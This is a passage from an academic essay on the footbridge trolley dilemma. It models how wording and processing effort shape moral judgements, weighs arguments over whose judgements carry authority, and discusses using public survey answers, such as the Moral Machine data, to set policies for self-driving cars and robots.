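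Let *p*₀ be the probability that she would act by default and *p* the probability that she acts after thinking. Let Δ*U* be the net number of lives that acting saves, which is 4 on the footbridge. She gains *p*Δ*U* on average, and the model sets the cost of moving from *p*₀ to *p* at 1/β times

*p* ln(*p*/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*₀))

This expression, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if she stays at her default and grows as she moves away. The number β is large when processing is cheap. She chooses the *p* for which the gain minus the cost is highest. At that point, raising *p* slightly would add as much cost as gain:

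Δ*U* = (1/β) × [ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀))]

The natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), is called the *logit* of *p*. A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, one of 10% has a logit of −2.2, and one of 90% has a logit of 2.2. If we multiply both sides by β and rearrange, we get

logit P(act) = logit *p*₀ + βΔ*U*

Her answer thus depends on where she starts and on how strongly the lives at stake move her. Friedrich also proves that if we cap the agent's processing instead of penalising it, β rises with the cap, so we can read β as the amount of processing she devotes to the lives. She stays at her default when β is 0 and almost certainly takes the better option when β is very large. But if *p*₀ is 0, no amount of processing will make her act, so the formula can also represent an absolute prohibition.

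More processing brings more utilitarian responses only if the decision-maker cares solely about the number of lives. Someone who minds killing as much as six extra deaths has a Δ*U* of 4 − 6 = −2. If she starts undecided (*p*₀ = 50%), she pushes 41% of the time when β is 0.19 but only 13% of the time when β is 0.93. More processing makes her refuse more often without making her less rational.

### Three fits to the same answers

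In 2016, 10% of people accepted the sacrifice in the footbridge story with a push under the partial description, and 69% did under the full one. Kusev and colleagues didn't apply this formula to their data, so what follows is only an illustration. It uses the same *p*₀ and β for everyone in a group, although these certainly vary between people.

If the default probability of pushing is 5%, its logit is −2.94. The logit of 10% is −2.20, and the lives at stake must account for the difference of 0.75, so β is 0.75/4, or about 0.19. Under the full description, the logit is 0.78, so the difference is 3.72 and β is 0.93. On this assumption, people gave the lives about five times as much processing when they read both outcomes in full.

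We could instead hold β at 0.5 and let the default vary. The lives then always contribute 0.5 × 4 = 2, so any difference between the descriptions must come from the default, which is the chance of choosing the sacrifice before counting lives. That chance is 1.5% under the partial description and 23% under the full one. On this reading, the full description made people more willing to choose the sacrifice from the start, and they thought no harder about the lives.

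A third way to fit the data is to assume that doubt about whether the push will work lowers its expected benefit. A reader who thinks the push has a probability *s* of stopping the trolley expects it to save 5*s* − 1 lives on balance. With a default of 5% and a β of 0.93, the model gives the observed 10% for a reader who puts the chance of success at 36%, and the observed 69% for one who is certain of it.

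| What changed | Partial description | Full description |
|---|---|---|
| Processing, with *p*₀ = 5% | β = 0.19 | β = 0.93 |
| The default, with β = 0.5 | *p*₀ = 1.5% | *p*₀ = 23% |
| Belief in success, with *p*₀ = 5% and β = 0.93 | *s* = 36% | *s* = 100% |

These correspond to the effort, wording and uncertainty explanations of the 2016 result. All three fit perfectly, which is easy with only two percentages to match, so we can't determine from the experiment which is right.

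### Saving two or ten instead of five

To separate the explanations, an experimenter has to vary the number of people on the track as well as the description. If ten people are on the track instead of five, pushing saves five more lives, and the logit rises by 5β. If the full description only shifts the default, β is the same in both versions, so the logit should rise equally in both. If it raises β, the logit should rise more in the full version, because people are more sensitive to the number of lives saved.

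Here is what each fit predicts for three sizes of group:

| What changed | Description | Two people | Five people | Ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing | Partial | 6% | 10% | 22% |
| | Full | 12% | 69% | 99.6% |
| The default | Partial | 2% | 10% | 58% |
| | Full | 33% | 69% | 96% |
| Belief in success | Partial | 4% | 10% | 37% |
| | Full | 12% | 69% | 99.6% |

Comparing logits is important here because percentage points can make people seem more sensitive to numbers under the partial description when only the default has changed. In that case, going from five people to ten adds 48 percentage points under the partial description and 28 under the full one, but 2.5 logits under both.

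Ten people may not be the best choice, because nearly everyone who read the full description would accept the push under any of the three explanations, and no experiment of ordinary size could distinguish 96% acceptance from 99.6%. With two people on the track, the full description should produce about 12% acceptance if processing changed and 33% if the default changed. By the usual approximation, about 70 people in each of four groups (two or five people on the track, with a partial or full description) would give an 80% chance of detecting a change in β as large as the one in the first fit.

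The test doesn't require people to value every life equally. If only the default changed, going from two people to five should have the same effect in both versions, however much people value the three extra lives. But the test can't distinguish limited processing from doubt that the push will work. A reader who thinks the push will probably fail has less reason to care how many people are on the track, so removing her doubt would also make her more sensitive to the number. To tell the two apart, the experimenter would have to ask what people believed, or state the chance of success and vary it.

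Differences between people could also mislead her. Some participants may always push and others never, whatever the numbers. If a description changed which people waver, she could mistake that for a change in β. Testing each person with several numbers would help.

Trémolière and Bonnefon varied the number of people saved together with memory load rather than with the description. Load should lower β and make the number matter less, but in their data the number mattered only under heavy load.

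### Rules learned from feedback

*Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025) reports two experiments in which people acquired the kind of default in Friedrich's formula within a few minutes. In the scenario, kidnappers held two groups of hostages. The participant could save one group, and the kidnappers would kill the other. A picture of a die represented each group, with small figures of people inside the spots.

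During 30 practice rounds, both groups always contained the same number of people, arranged differently. Some participants were told "correct" when they chose the die with fewer spots and more people in each, and others when they chose the die with more spots. A third set got no feedback. Everyone then made 20 more choices without feedback. In the first experiment, with 130 participants, the groups were still equal in size, and participants kept using the rule they had learned.

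In the second experiment, with 240 people, one group was larger in the final 20 rounds. The table gives the share of choices that saved the larger group:

| The larger group was on the die with | Learned rule conflicted | No feedback | Learned rule agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer spots | 66% | 89% | 96% |
| More spots | 67% | 85% | 97% |

The researchers conclude that people drop a learned rule when it conflicts with saving more lives. Participants who had learned an arbitrary rule about spots on a die dropped it in about two thirds of such choices. But people who had received no feedback saved the larger group in 85% to 89% of choices, so the rule still led participants to save the smaller group about 20 percentage points more often.

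In the formula's terms, the practice rounds seem to have shifted the default. Training moved the share by between 1.0 and 1.7 logits, up when the rule people had learned agreed with the numbers and down when it conflicted with them. A change in β alone wouldn't produce this pattern, since it would make people more or less sensitive to the numbers whichever rule they had learned.

The averages hide large differences between people. Where the rule conflicted with the numbers, the standard deviation was 35 to 39 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 where it agreed, so some participants must have kept to the rule most of the time while others mostly ignored it. Those who had followed the rule most consistently during practice were less likely to save the larger group later (correlations of −0.63 and −0.71). These correlations suggest that the best learners were the most likely to stick with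 the rule, although the researchers interpret them as a sign that people who had learned the rule switched away from it.

The hostage story also leaves out what makes the footbridge dilemma hard, which is having to harm someone and use him as a means. The participant does neither, because the kidnappers do the killing whichever group she picks. Foot would have said that she has only duties to aid, and a deontologist can save the larger group with a clear conscience. The experiment shows that many people will give up a rule about spots to save more lives, but this is weak evidence about whether they would give up a rule against killing. As *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* acknowledges, real moral rules usually have a meaning that people understand.

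The researchers argue that people may do well to adapt their moral rules to their circumstances, though they note that others often treat a switch between utilitarian and non-utilitarian answers as an error. Their argument fits the resource-rational view, but the participants who kept to the rule had also adapted to their circumstances, since the experimenter had told them for 30 rounds that it was correct.

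### Whether the models explain too much

A critic may suspect that researchers can make any behaviour look rational by choosing how much effort they assume thinking takes. They can assume that thinking took little effort if people push and a lot if they refuse. The three fits to the 2016 data support this suspicion, because each represents the same percentages as the choices of an agent who does the best she can within her limits.

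Agrawal and Danks discuss an earlier version of the complaint, to which Danks had himself contributed. It was aimed at psychologists who explain people's judgements as rational inferences from probabilities. Critics objected that these explanations depend on untested extra assumptions, and one common assumption didn't even look rational. Suppose a prize is behind door A 10% of the time and behind door B 90% of the time. Many people choose A in about 10% of rounds and so win only 82% of the time, although they would win 90% of the time by always choosing B. Much of the evidence fitted the psychologists' models only if people behaved like this. In 2014, Edward Vul and colleagues offered a compromise, arguing that the behaviour could be rational. If imagining outcomes takes effort, a person might imagine just one and act on it, and would then choose A 10% of the time. But the effort of imagining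 is a further assumption, which also needs testing.

The best reply is to state the assumptions in advance and derive a prediction from them that could turn out false. If people imagine few outcomes because it takes effort, they should imagine more when the stakes are higher, and so choose B more often. Agrawal and Danks report that people do, and they make two predictions of their own. People should be more willing to reconsider even a very strong rule if enough is at stake, and people with more experience of a kind of case should develop finer-grained rules for it. Maier and colleagues went further and registered their predictions before their first experiment. One was that people would come to rely more on rules when rules worked, and the opposite result would have been evidence against their account.

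Some predictions are harder to refute. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum of money to share with another. People tend to give away a smaller proportion when the sum is larger, and Agrawal and Danks take this as evidence that higher stakes make people reconsider a norm of fairness. They admit that the effect is weaker than one might expect, and suggest that the norm may be powerful or that other norms may be involved. That could be true, but with enough additional norms the model could fit almost any result.

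Someone who thinks that the full description of the footbridge made people process more could likewise commit herself, before collecting data, to a prediction that reducing the number of people on the track from five to two will lower the logit more under the full description than under the partial one. If the two drops are equal, she should give up the claim that β rose, even though she could still find costs that make everybody's answers rational.

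## Whether better-informed judgements have more authority

A model that accounts for the effort of thinking can make both answers to the footbridge dilemma look sensible, so we can't use it to decide which to follow. A natural suggestion is to follow the answer people give when they know more. If a patient refuses an operation, then agrees to it once her doctor has explained the risks, we act on her second decision. In a 2016 study, more people chose to save the five when they read about both outcomes, so perhaps people ought to save the five.

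That comparison assumes that two differences between the cases don't matter. The patient learned something she hadn't known, whereas people in the 2016 experiment could have worked out the added fact for themselves. She was also deciding about her own body, where most of us think the final decision should be hers, while they were deciding about somebody else's life.

### The fully informed judge

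Some philosophers have built theories on the thought behind the patient's case. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. His observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine how things are for everyone involved, has no stake in the outcome, feels no special love or hatred for anybody, and is consistent, but is otherwise a normal human being. Firth excluded moral facts because the definition would be circular if the observer had to know what was right before approving of it.

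Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if the person would still have it after repeatedly bringing the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy. For example, a fear of dogs left over from childhood isn't rational if it would fade once the person kept thinking about how rarely dogs bite.

Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that someone's good is what a fully and vividly informed version of her would want her actual self to want. This may differ from what the informed version would want for herself. For example, she would not need a map, but would want her uninformed self to carry one.

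Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, uses an example to show why such theories appeal. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. What she would want if she knew this seems a better guide to her good than what she wants now. Sobel counts Harsanyi and Rawls among those who have held versions of the idea.

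None of this yet supports the push. Brandt's test concerns what it is rational to want, and Railton's adviser concerns what is good for oneself. Railton drew moral conclusions only by adding that everyone's interests count equally, which a deontologist can dispute. Firth's theory is about morality, but an observer with all the qualities on his list might still be appalled by the push. Brandt objected in 1955 that two such observers might disagree.

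### Knowing too much, or too vividly

David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks desires make things good should prefer informed desires to actual ones. According to Sobel, he compared this to checking a watch. We make sure the battery is charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If it were three o'clock *because* the watch read three, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Likewise, someone who corrects people's desires seems to assume there is already a right answer for those desires to track.

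Sobel replies that information gives people a more accurate idea of the option they are judging. To test carefully which ice cream someone likes best, a tester might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order. The tester can do this without knowing in advance which flavour should win.

Yet Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had called the full-information approach unworkable. To know what several possible lives are like, a judge would apparently have to live them. If she lives them one after another and remembers each, her memories will change what the later lives are like. Suppose instead that she forgets each life before starting the next and regains all the memories at the end. She may then have judged the lives differently at different times, and she needs a reason to trust her last opinion.

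Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises a related problem about choices that change who we are, such as the choice between a secular and a religious life. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. Only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate each life, so an adviser who could appreciate both might have no character of her own on which to base a preference. Rosati also doubts that people must care what their advisers want. Norlin compares this to someone who hates chocolate, who needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her would like it.

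One reply is to lower the standard. Norlin suggests that the adviser could know everything the person is *capable* of knowing. *Against utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Sobel's argument, points out that the difficulties mostly disappear if the judge may make mistakes. Both concessions seem reasonable, since nobody requires a perfect judge before trusting the patient's second decision.

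The footbridge dilemma mostly avoids this problem, because an ordinary reader can compare one death with five without living six lives. But the adviser's character is still a worry, because someone who had vividly imagined thousands of deaths might be wiser about killing or just numb to it. Ines would want to know which before following the adviser.

Vividness is a problem for ordinary readers too. A patient who pictures every cut of the scalpel may refuse an operation she needs, even though all her beliefs about it are true. Pushing the man seems more urgent if we picture the families of the five workmen, and more monstrous if we picture his face as he loses his balance. Alzahrani's pictures made people rate the sacrifice as more appropriate without supplying the missing fact. Brandt and Railton can answer that their judge pictures *everything* vividly, whereas an experimenter has to choose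 what to picture.

### A text that repeats the facts

The only fact that the full description in 2016 added to the footbridge story is that the man will live if nobody pushes him. This fact counts *against* pushing on any of the moral theories in dispute. Suppose a reader of the short text suspected that the man might die anyway, with probability *r*. Pushing him would then save 4 + *r* lives on average. Once she learns that he is safe, the benefit falls to 4, so a utilitarian has slightly less reason to push. A deontologist now knows that the man is not involved in the danger.

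Acceptance of the push on the footbridge nevertheless rose from 10% to 69%. If people had only been taking the new fact into account, acceptance should have fallen or stayed the same. Kusev and colleagues could argue that the fuller text stopped readers from imagining other endings. But repetition alone can do that, in which case the new answers don't get their authority from the added fact.

If only knowledge matters, repetition gives an answer no extra authority, because the reader already knew that the five would die. Brandt's test is more favourable to repetition. He asked people to bring facts to mind repeatedly because a person can know something without ever letting it affect what she wants. His reasoning is probably the best philosophical support for Kusev and colleagues, and it is close to Kahneman's idea of accessibility.

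But Brandt wanted people to dwell on all the relevant facts. The 2016 text repeated that the five would die, while the new answer options left out the push. This is like giving the taster in Sobel's ice-cream test a second helping of one flavour. A fairer text would also repeat, just as often and in varying order, that the man is in no danger, that he hasn't agreed to anything, and that the reader would be killing him.

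### Discrediting a judgement by its origin

Peter Singer argued in 2005 that we should distrust refusals to push because of their evolutionary origins, and Greene developed the argument in 2008. For most of our evolutionary history, people lived in small groups and could harm one another only at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling. They developed an immediate emotional response to such violence, which flipping a switch doesn't trigger. Singer saw no moral importance in whether someone is killed by a method that was available a million years ago or by one invented in the last two hundred years.

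Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, sets out what he considers the best version of the argument:

1. The emotional process behind deontological judgements responds to whether a harm is personal.
2. Whether a harm is personal makes no moral difference.
3. So this process responds to something morally irrelevant.
4. So deontological judgements, unlike utilitarian ones, carry no weight.

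Berker doubts the first premise, which is a claim about psychology. He borrows a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm in which five people are sitting on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. You can push the turntable to move them out of the way, but it will hit a bystander and kill him. Kamm thinks you may push it, although this harm counts as personal by the criteria that Greene and colleagues used in 2001. Greene has since given up those criteria. In a 2009 study, he and his colleagues proposed that people object when someone intentionally harms a victim using their own muscular force.

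The second premise is a moral claim that no brain scan could establish, as Singer and Greene agree. Berker's main objection is that the argument's force comes entirely from this premise, so the argument would be just as strong without the word "emotional" or any mention of evolution. He grants that harming someone with bare hands is no worse in itself than harming them from a distance. But he doubts that deontological judgements depend on so crude a distinction, and thinks the second premise may look false once we know what those judgements do depend on.

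The experiments by McHugh and colleagues support him on this, since bodily force mattered less to people than whether the rescue depended on the victim's death. Many philosophers who think force is irrelevant still believe it matters whether we use a person as a means.

The last step also fails if utilitarian judgements are open to the same charge. A deontologist can say that these judgements ignore what philosophers call the separateness of persons. On this view, the five gain their lives, but this does not compensate the one man for his loss, because he is a different person. Each side then accuses the other of missing what matters, which, as Berker observes, is the dispute we started with.

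Singer and Greene could argue more simply that our aversion to pushing evolved for a world that no longer exists, but our concern for other people's welfare presumably evolved too. Berker finds it hard to believe Singer's claim that consequentialist intuitions don't seem to be a product of our evolutionary past. He adds that our capacity for mathematics and science also has an evolutionary basis, and that nobody who relies on experiments can consistently discredit that capacity. Kahane similarly argued in 2011 that debunking deontological intuitions in this way tends to debunk utilitarian ones too.

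### Greene's reply

In *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, which he marked as work in progress, Greene (2010) accepts that he needs a moral premise but maintains that the science still contributes to his argument. He compares it to an argument about juries. Researchers have found that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in death penalty cases. If race ought to be irrelevant, some of those decisions are unfair. We supply the moral premise, but we couldn't draw the conclusion without the research.

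It would be hard to deny that psychology does some work in an argument like this. It can show that we respond to something we ourselves consider irrelevant. (Greene also reports that people's doubts about whether the plan would work explain only about a tenth of the gap between the switch and footbridge cases, so the gap isn't mainly a disagreement about the facts.)

In the jury example, we can know that race makes a difference without knowing which decisions to correct, since juries may be too harsh on some defendants or too lenient on others. Similarly, someone who approves of killing by a switch but not by a push, and decides that the difference shouldn't matter, can give up either judgement. Berker notes that Thomson gave up the first, and by 2008 thought it wrong for a bystander to turn the trolley.

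Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, gives another reason to side with the utilitarian answer. He argues that automatic emotional responses serve us well on familiar problems, but that we should rely more on controlled reasoning for unfamiliar ones, and he thinks such reasoning favours some forms of consequentialism. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, criticises Greene's notion of unfamiliarity. The footbridge case shows that the notion is hard to apply, because although few of us have had to stop a trolley, people have long experience of killing one another for what they took to be good reasons. Moreover, Rehren found that telling people to think harder did not make them much more willing to push.

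### Departures from the best consequences

In *Are Moral Judgments Rational?*, the psychologist Jonathan Baron (2025) treats utilitarianism as the standard for moral judgement, much as other psychologists use logic as the standard for reasoning, and calls systematic departures from it biases. He doesn't defend the theory directly, but he offers those who reject it a more modest reason to be interested. If people keep departing from the best consequences in the same direction, we shouldn't be surprised when things turn out worse than they might have, and people who follow other rules can at least learn how much worse the consequences of those rules are.

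Baron's strongest example is the whooping cough vaccine of the 1980s, which could cause an illness much like the one it prevented, but at a far lower rate. Many people in a laboratory study would have refused such a vaccine for themselves, even though refusing it raises a person's own risk, and people also opposed making it compulsory. Baron finds it inconsistent to call a choice rational for each individual but immoral for the whole population.

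The argument works well for vaccines but doesn't carry over easily to the footbridge. Everyone who takes the vaccine lowers her own risk, whereas the man on the bridge was already safe and gains nothing from being pushed. We could say that he would have agreed to the push before he knew which person he would be, but that relies again on the veil of ignorance and the moral assumptions behind it.

Baron also describes a test that doesn't require the experimenter to know the right answer. Researchers ask people which option would have the best consequences overall, and separately what should be done. In a 1993 study, 39% of participants said they would vote for a large tax on petrol to reduce global warming. Of those who would vote against it, 48% thought it would do more good than harm. When these opponents gave their reasons, 85% mentioned that the tax was unfair and 75% that it would hurt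 some people.

These voters knowingly chose what they thought had worse consequences, so they weren't being utilitarians, but that doesn't show they were confused. Baron counts something as a consequence only if people value it regardless of how it came about, so whether anyone treated the drivers unfairly doesn't count. If the voters cared about that as well, their answers are consistent, just as Ines's are.

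Some of the biases he describes don't depend on utilitarianism. In one study, a couple earning $25,000 a year paid $3,000 in tax if they had two children and $4,000 if they had none. People thought the $1,000 difference was too large when the researchers called it a surcharge on childless couples, and too small when they called it a bonus for parents. These judgements contradict each other, whatever we think about taxing families.

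### What a count of deaths leaves out

A deontologist can agree that better-informed judgements are better, but object that a count of deaths leaves out facts about the man who would be pushed. He is in no danger, he hasn't consented, and the plan works only if the trolley hits him. She thinks these facts give him a right not to be pushed, and that a reader who ignores them is badly informed.

A utilitarian might reply that the description can't include the right as a fact, because the right is in dispute. That is fair, and it is why Firth's observer knows only non-moral facts. But the man's lack of consent is a non-moral fact, and an experimenter who leaves it out as irrelevant has to assume that only the outcomes matter.

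Kusev and colleagues built the utilitarian side of this dispute into their scoring when they counted saving the five as rational. A psychologist who followed Kant could have scored the same answers the other way:

| "Rational" means | Partial description | Full description |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the five | 27% | 83% |
| Refusing to kill the one | 73% | 17% |

By the second rule, the experiment shows that a full description makes people irrational. The participants' answers are identical in both rows, so we can't use them to decide which rule is correct. Kusev and colleagues can claim only that if the right act is always the one that saves the most lives, then more people chose the right act after reading the full description. The experiment provides no evidence for that assumption about the right act.

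### Starting from common ground

To avoid the circle, someone who favours the push has to begin with something that people who refuse it also accept.

An experimenter could show the same people both versions of the dilemma, add the facts about the man's position, point out where their answers differed, and ask which answer they want to keep. If most kept the answer in favour of the sacrifice and explained that they had overlooked something the first time, their refusals would have been mistakes by their own standards. People do sometimes revise moral rules in this way. Baron reports that many people say they would never break certain rules, whatever the benefit, but that most of them admit exceptions when a researcher asks them to think hard about possible cases. However, someone can admit that some benefit would be large enough without agreeing that saving four extra lives is.

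She could also begin with Berker's concession that using bare hands makes no moral difference in itself. The 2016 experiment suits this argument because the man's body stops the trolley in all four stories, whether the reader pushes him or uses a switch. The odds of accepting the switch were 7.8 times the odds of accepting the push under the partial description, and 2.7 times under the full one. If that drop is real, people who read the full description were less affected by a difference that hardly any philosopher would defend as morally relevant, which is a better reason to trust their judgements than the number who saved the five.

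The evidence for the drop is weak, though, since the drop could be due to chance or to the new answer options. The concession also doesn't support either answer, because a person can treat the push and the switch alike by accepting both or refusing both.

It does challenge Ines's refusal. If she objects to the push only because she would use her hands, she can say little to defend refusing. If she objects to using a man's body to stop a trolley, many philosophers take her reason seriously, but she will also have to refuse to drop him through a trap door. To persuade her to do either, someone would have to argue that using him in this way is no worse than letting the five die, and knowing more about how people answer would not settle that.

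## Using dilemma judgements to guide machines

An engineer who programs a self-driving car or a rescue robot can't leave moral dilemmas unresolved, because the machine will do something in an emergency even if she hasn't decided what it should do. She might think it fairest to ask the public, but if people answer differently after a short description than after a long one, she has to choose which answers to follow, if any.

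### Four policies

She has at least four options. Each fits a different explanation of the 2016 result, though no explanation proves a policy right.

| Policy | Explanation that favours it |
|---|---|
| Copy people's raw judgements | People understood the short text, and the longer text and new question swayed them |
| Copy their judgements under a full description | The short text left people with real doubts, or with work they didn't do |
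| Infer principles from the judgements and argue about those | Both wordings sway people, and each brings out something they care about |
| Do not imitate human judgement | People use shortcuts that suit human limits, which a machine may not share |

Copying raw judgements is a problem because people always answer a particular question. Experimenters chose both the usual footbridge question, which asks only about the push, and the longer one that Kusev and colleagues used. Copying judgements made under a full description assumes that somebody can write one that is both full and fair, and the engineer would need a more even-handed description than the 2016 text.

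If she looks for principles instead, she treats the answers as evidence of what people care about and asks whether those things should matter. Participants in the study by McHugh and colleagues objected to bodily force and, more strongly, to using someone's death as the means of rescue. She could drop the first concern, keep the second and publish her reasons so that others can dispute them. This is slower than counting votes, and she will need moral premises that surveys can't provide.

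If people's answers to moral dilemmas mainly reflect how little they can process at once, it makes sense for a machine's designer to ignore human judgement. But the designer would then have to find the machine's goals somewhere else.

### Whoever writes the question

Suppose a company trains a system on the 2016 answers and has it do whatever the majority chose. In the footbridge story with a push, 36 of the 40 people who read the partial description refused to push, so a system trained on their answers would refuse too. Of the 35 people who read the full description, 24 accepted pushing, so a system trained on their answers would push. The emergency and the voting rule are the same in both cases, so whether the system kills the man depends on how much the writer of the question described.

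The majority judgement also reverses in two of the other three stories, the trolley with a push and the footbridge with a switch. The system acts the same way under both descriptions only for the trolley with a switch.

The company might try to be neutral by mixing the two sets of answers. If a share *m* of the answers comes from people who read the full description, the share in favour of pushing is 0.10 + 0.59*m*, which passes one half when *m* is about 0.68. The system refuses to push if the company uses equal numbers from each set, and pushes if three answers come from people who read the full description for every one from people who read the partial description. The company therefore still chooses the policy when it chooses the mixture.

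Smaller wording effects could also change the outcome when opinion is closely divided. On the Moral Machine website, 51% accepted the push. McDonald and colleagues' lower estimate of the average wording effect is about the difference between 45% and 55%, which would reverse that majority.

### The Moral Machine and its critics

The Moral Machine collected answers from 2016 to 2020. Its best-known results, published in 2018 as *The Moral Machine experiment*, come from dilemmas about a self-driving car that has to kill one of two groups. The groups differed in features such as number, age, sex, fitness and social status. Across some 40 million decisions, most visitors strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

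The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected in 2020 that the site made visitors choose between the groups. When they also let people say that a car should treat both groups equally, people favoured equal treatment. Someone who picks the child over the pensioner when forced to choose may not want cars to consider age at all. The experiments with maximin and with compromises in war likewise found preferences that a choice between two extremes would have hidden. But equal treatment is less help in the footbridge dilemma, where the disputed difference is how many people would die and how.

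The philosopher Johanna Thoma lists other objections. Crashes like these are rare, so it may be more useful to work out how cars should balance risks in ordinary driving. The scenarios state the outcomes as certain, whereas a real car estimates the probabilities of where everything around it will move. People may also judge badly when they first consider a situation.

Defenders reply that public judgements can inform policy without dictating it. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) similarly think that such surveys cannot establish moral truths but can help identify considerations that matter. This is a good answer to the fear that online surveys would decide policy, but it doesn't remove the problem of wording. A regulator who hears only that 69% would push is badly informed. She would learn more from seeing both descriptions with both sets of answers and asking why they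 differ, because she would then be looking for principles instead of copying answers.

### Learning a policy by vote

Some researchers have proposed giving the public a more direct role. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used the answers of 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors to build a system that learns a model of society's preferences in advance. When a dilemma arises, the system combines those preferences to pick an option.

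*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) describes how a car might use this method. The system infers how much weight each participant gives to each feature of an outcome, then averages the weights across participants. The car scores each option by multiplying the value of each feature by its average weight and adding up the results, then takes the option with the highest score.

Averaging weights is different from counting votes. Take the penalty *k*, which measures in deaths how much a person minds killing someone. If everyone gives each life saved a weight of 1, pushing one man to save five scores 4 − *k*. Here are two invented populations:

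| Population | Would push | Average *k* | The system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% have a *k* of 0, 60% have a *k* of 6 | 40% | 3.6 | Pushes |
| 95% have a *k* of 0, 5% have a *k* of 100 | 95% | 5 | Refuses |

The system overrules the majority in both populations. In the first, those who refuse care only slightly more than they need to in order to outweigh the majority, and in the second, a few people care enormously. An engineer could rescale the weights to limit the influence of those few, but she would have to decide how much influence strong feelings deserve.

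*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* examines the fairness of this method in a simplified setting where everyone within a group has the same preferences, and warns that the problems it finds don't simply disappear when group members differ. One response is to give each group a fair share of the decisions over time. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests voting rules designed for this on Moral Machine data, using models of whole countries as voters over 100 rounds of decisions. Sharing out decisions seems reasonable for a town's spending, but if 69% of people favour the push, a strictly proportional system would push about 69% of the time, and a man's life would depend on whose turn it was. The 2023 paper cautions that its results don't show that such models are fit to automate moral reasoning.

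### Asking the same person again

Using a survey to teach a system someone's preferences assumes that they would give much the same answers next week. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) questions this assumption and cites earlier work in which people's answers to a standard moral questionnaire were not fully consistent from one occasion to the next. If someone's answers vary, the system may act for years on preferences that reflected only a passing mood.

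Random variation in people's answers from one occasion to the next would matter less in a vote among millions, since opposite changes roughly cancel out. But if everybody reads the same one-sided question, it biases their answers in the same direction, and asking a million more people won't remove the bias. In Alzahrani's third experiment, the same people's answers differed greatly within a single session because the descriptions differed.

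Instability causes more trouble when a system chooses each question according to the previous answers, a technique called active learning. Suppose the system is estimating someone's *k*. It first asks about five people on the track, and she refuses to push, so it infers that her *k* is at least 4 and asks about eight people, then twelve. If she refused only because the wording put her off, and would push to save three on another day, the system will never detect this, because it has stopped asking about small groups. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) therefore advises designers to examine their assumptions about people's preferences, and how much answers are likely to vary, before they use the technique.

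### One driver or a whole fleet

Even a stable answer to a fair question may address the wrong problem. As Thoma points out, survey respondents judge what one driver or one car should do, but a designer decides for thousands of cars at once. Nobody had to make that choice before such machines existed.

Thoma gives the example of a rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in choosing the first to be sure of saving somebody.

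Now suppose a designer has to settle 100 such choices in advance, all in the same way. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, and the chance that it saves fewer than 100 is only about 1 in 2,300. The caution that seemed sensible in a single case would almost certainly save fewer people here. If designers copy people's judgements about single cases, they will copy this caution. Thoma doesn't think it is obvious which perspective designers should take.

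Her calculation assumes that the 100 cases are independent, which can easily be false for identical machines. Engineers might not know whether pushing a heavy object in front of a trolley works 90% or 10% of the time, and think both equally likely. Over 100 footbridge emergencies, robots that always push a man would leave about 150 people dead if it works 90% of the time and 550 if it works 10% of the time, compared with 500 if they never push. The average of 350 is lower than 500, but there is an even chance that the whole fleet does more harm than good, and further emergencies won't make that chance any smaller.

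The wider perspective also does little to answer an objection to killing, because the penalty grows with the number of pushes. Someone with a *k* of 6 who knew that every push would succeed would count 100 pushes as 100 deaths plus a penalty of 600, which is still worse than 500 deaths. The designer can more plausibly add that the same people will be passengers on some days and pedestrians on others, which brings back the arguments about choosing without knowing one's place.

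### Judging the robot and judging its engineers

Chen and Xie tested whether people apply the same standard to a machine and to those who program it. In August 2025 they told 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train with four miners on board. If nobody diverts it, it will hit a wall and kill all four. If it goes on to a side rail, it will kill one miner there. Each participant judged one of four agents:

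| Agent | Diverting is permissible | The agent should do it |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that the company's engineers have programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, who decide how to program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the robot much as they judged the repairman. When the text mentioned the engineers, fewer people approved of diverting the train, even when the question was about the robot. Chen and Xie suggest that people apply stricter moral rules when they can see that a human made the decision. They also note that programmers, unlike people in an emergency, have plenty of time to think.

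Most readers could have inferred that somebody had programmed the robot. The additional text made this fact more accessible, much like the statement in the 2016 text that the man would live if nobody pushed him. But this time the fuller description made people less willing to sacrifice one person for several, so it would be hard to argue that full descriptions generally bring out a hidden wish to save the most lives.

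The differences are modest, and with about 250 people per group their exact size is uncertain. A majority favoured diverting the train in every version. But if the company required a two-thirds majority, diverting would be approved if people were asked what the robot should do, but not if they were asked what its engineers should program it to do.

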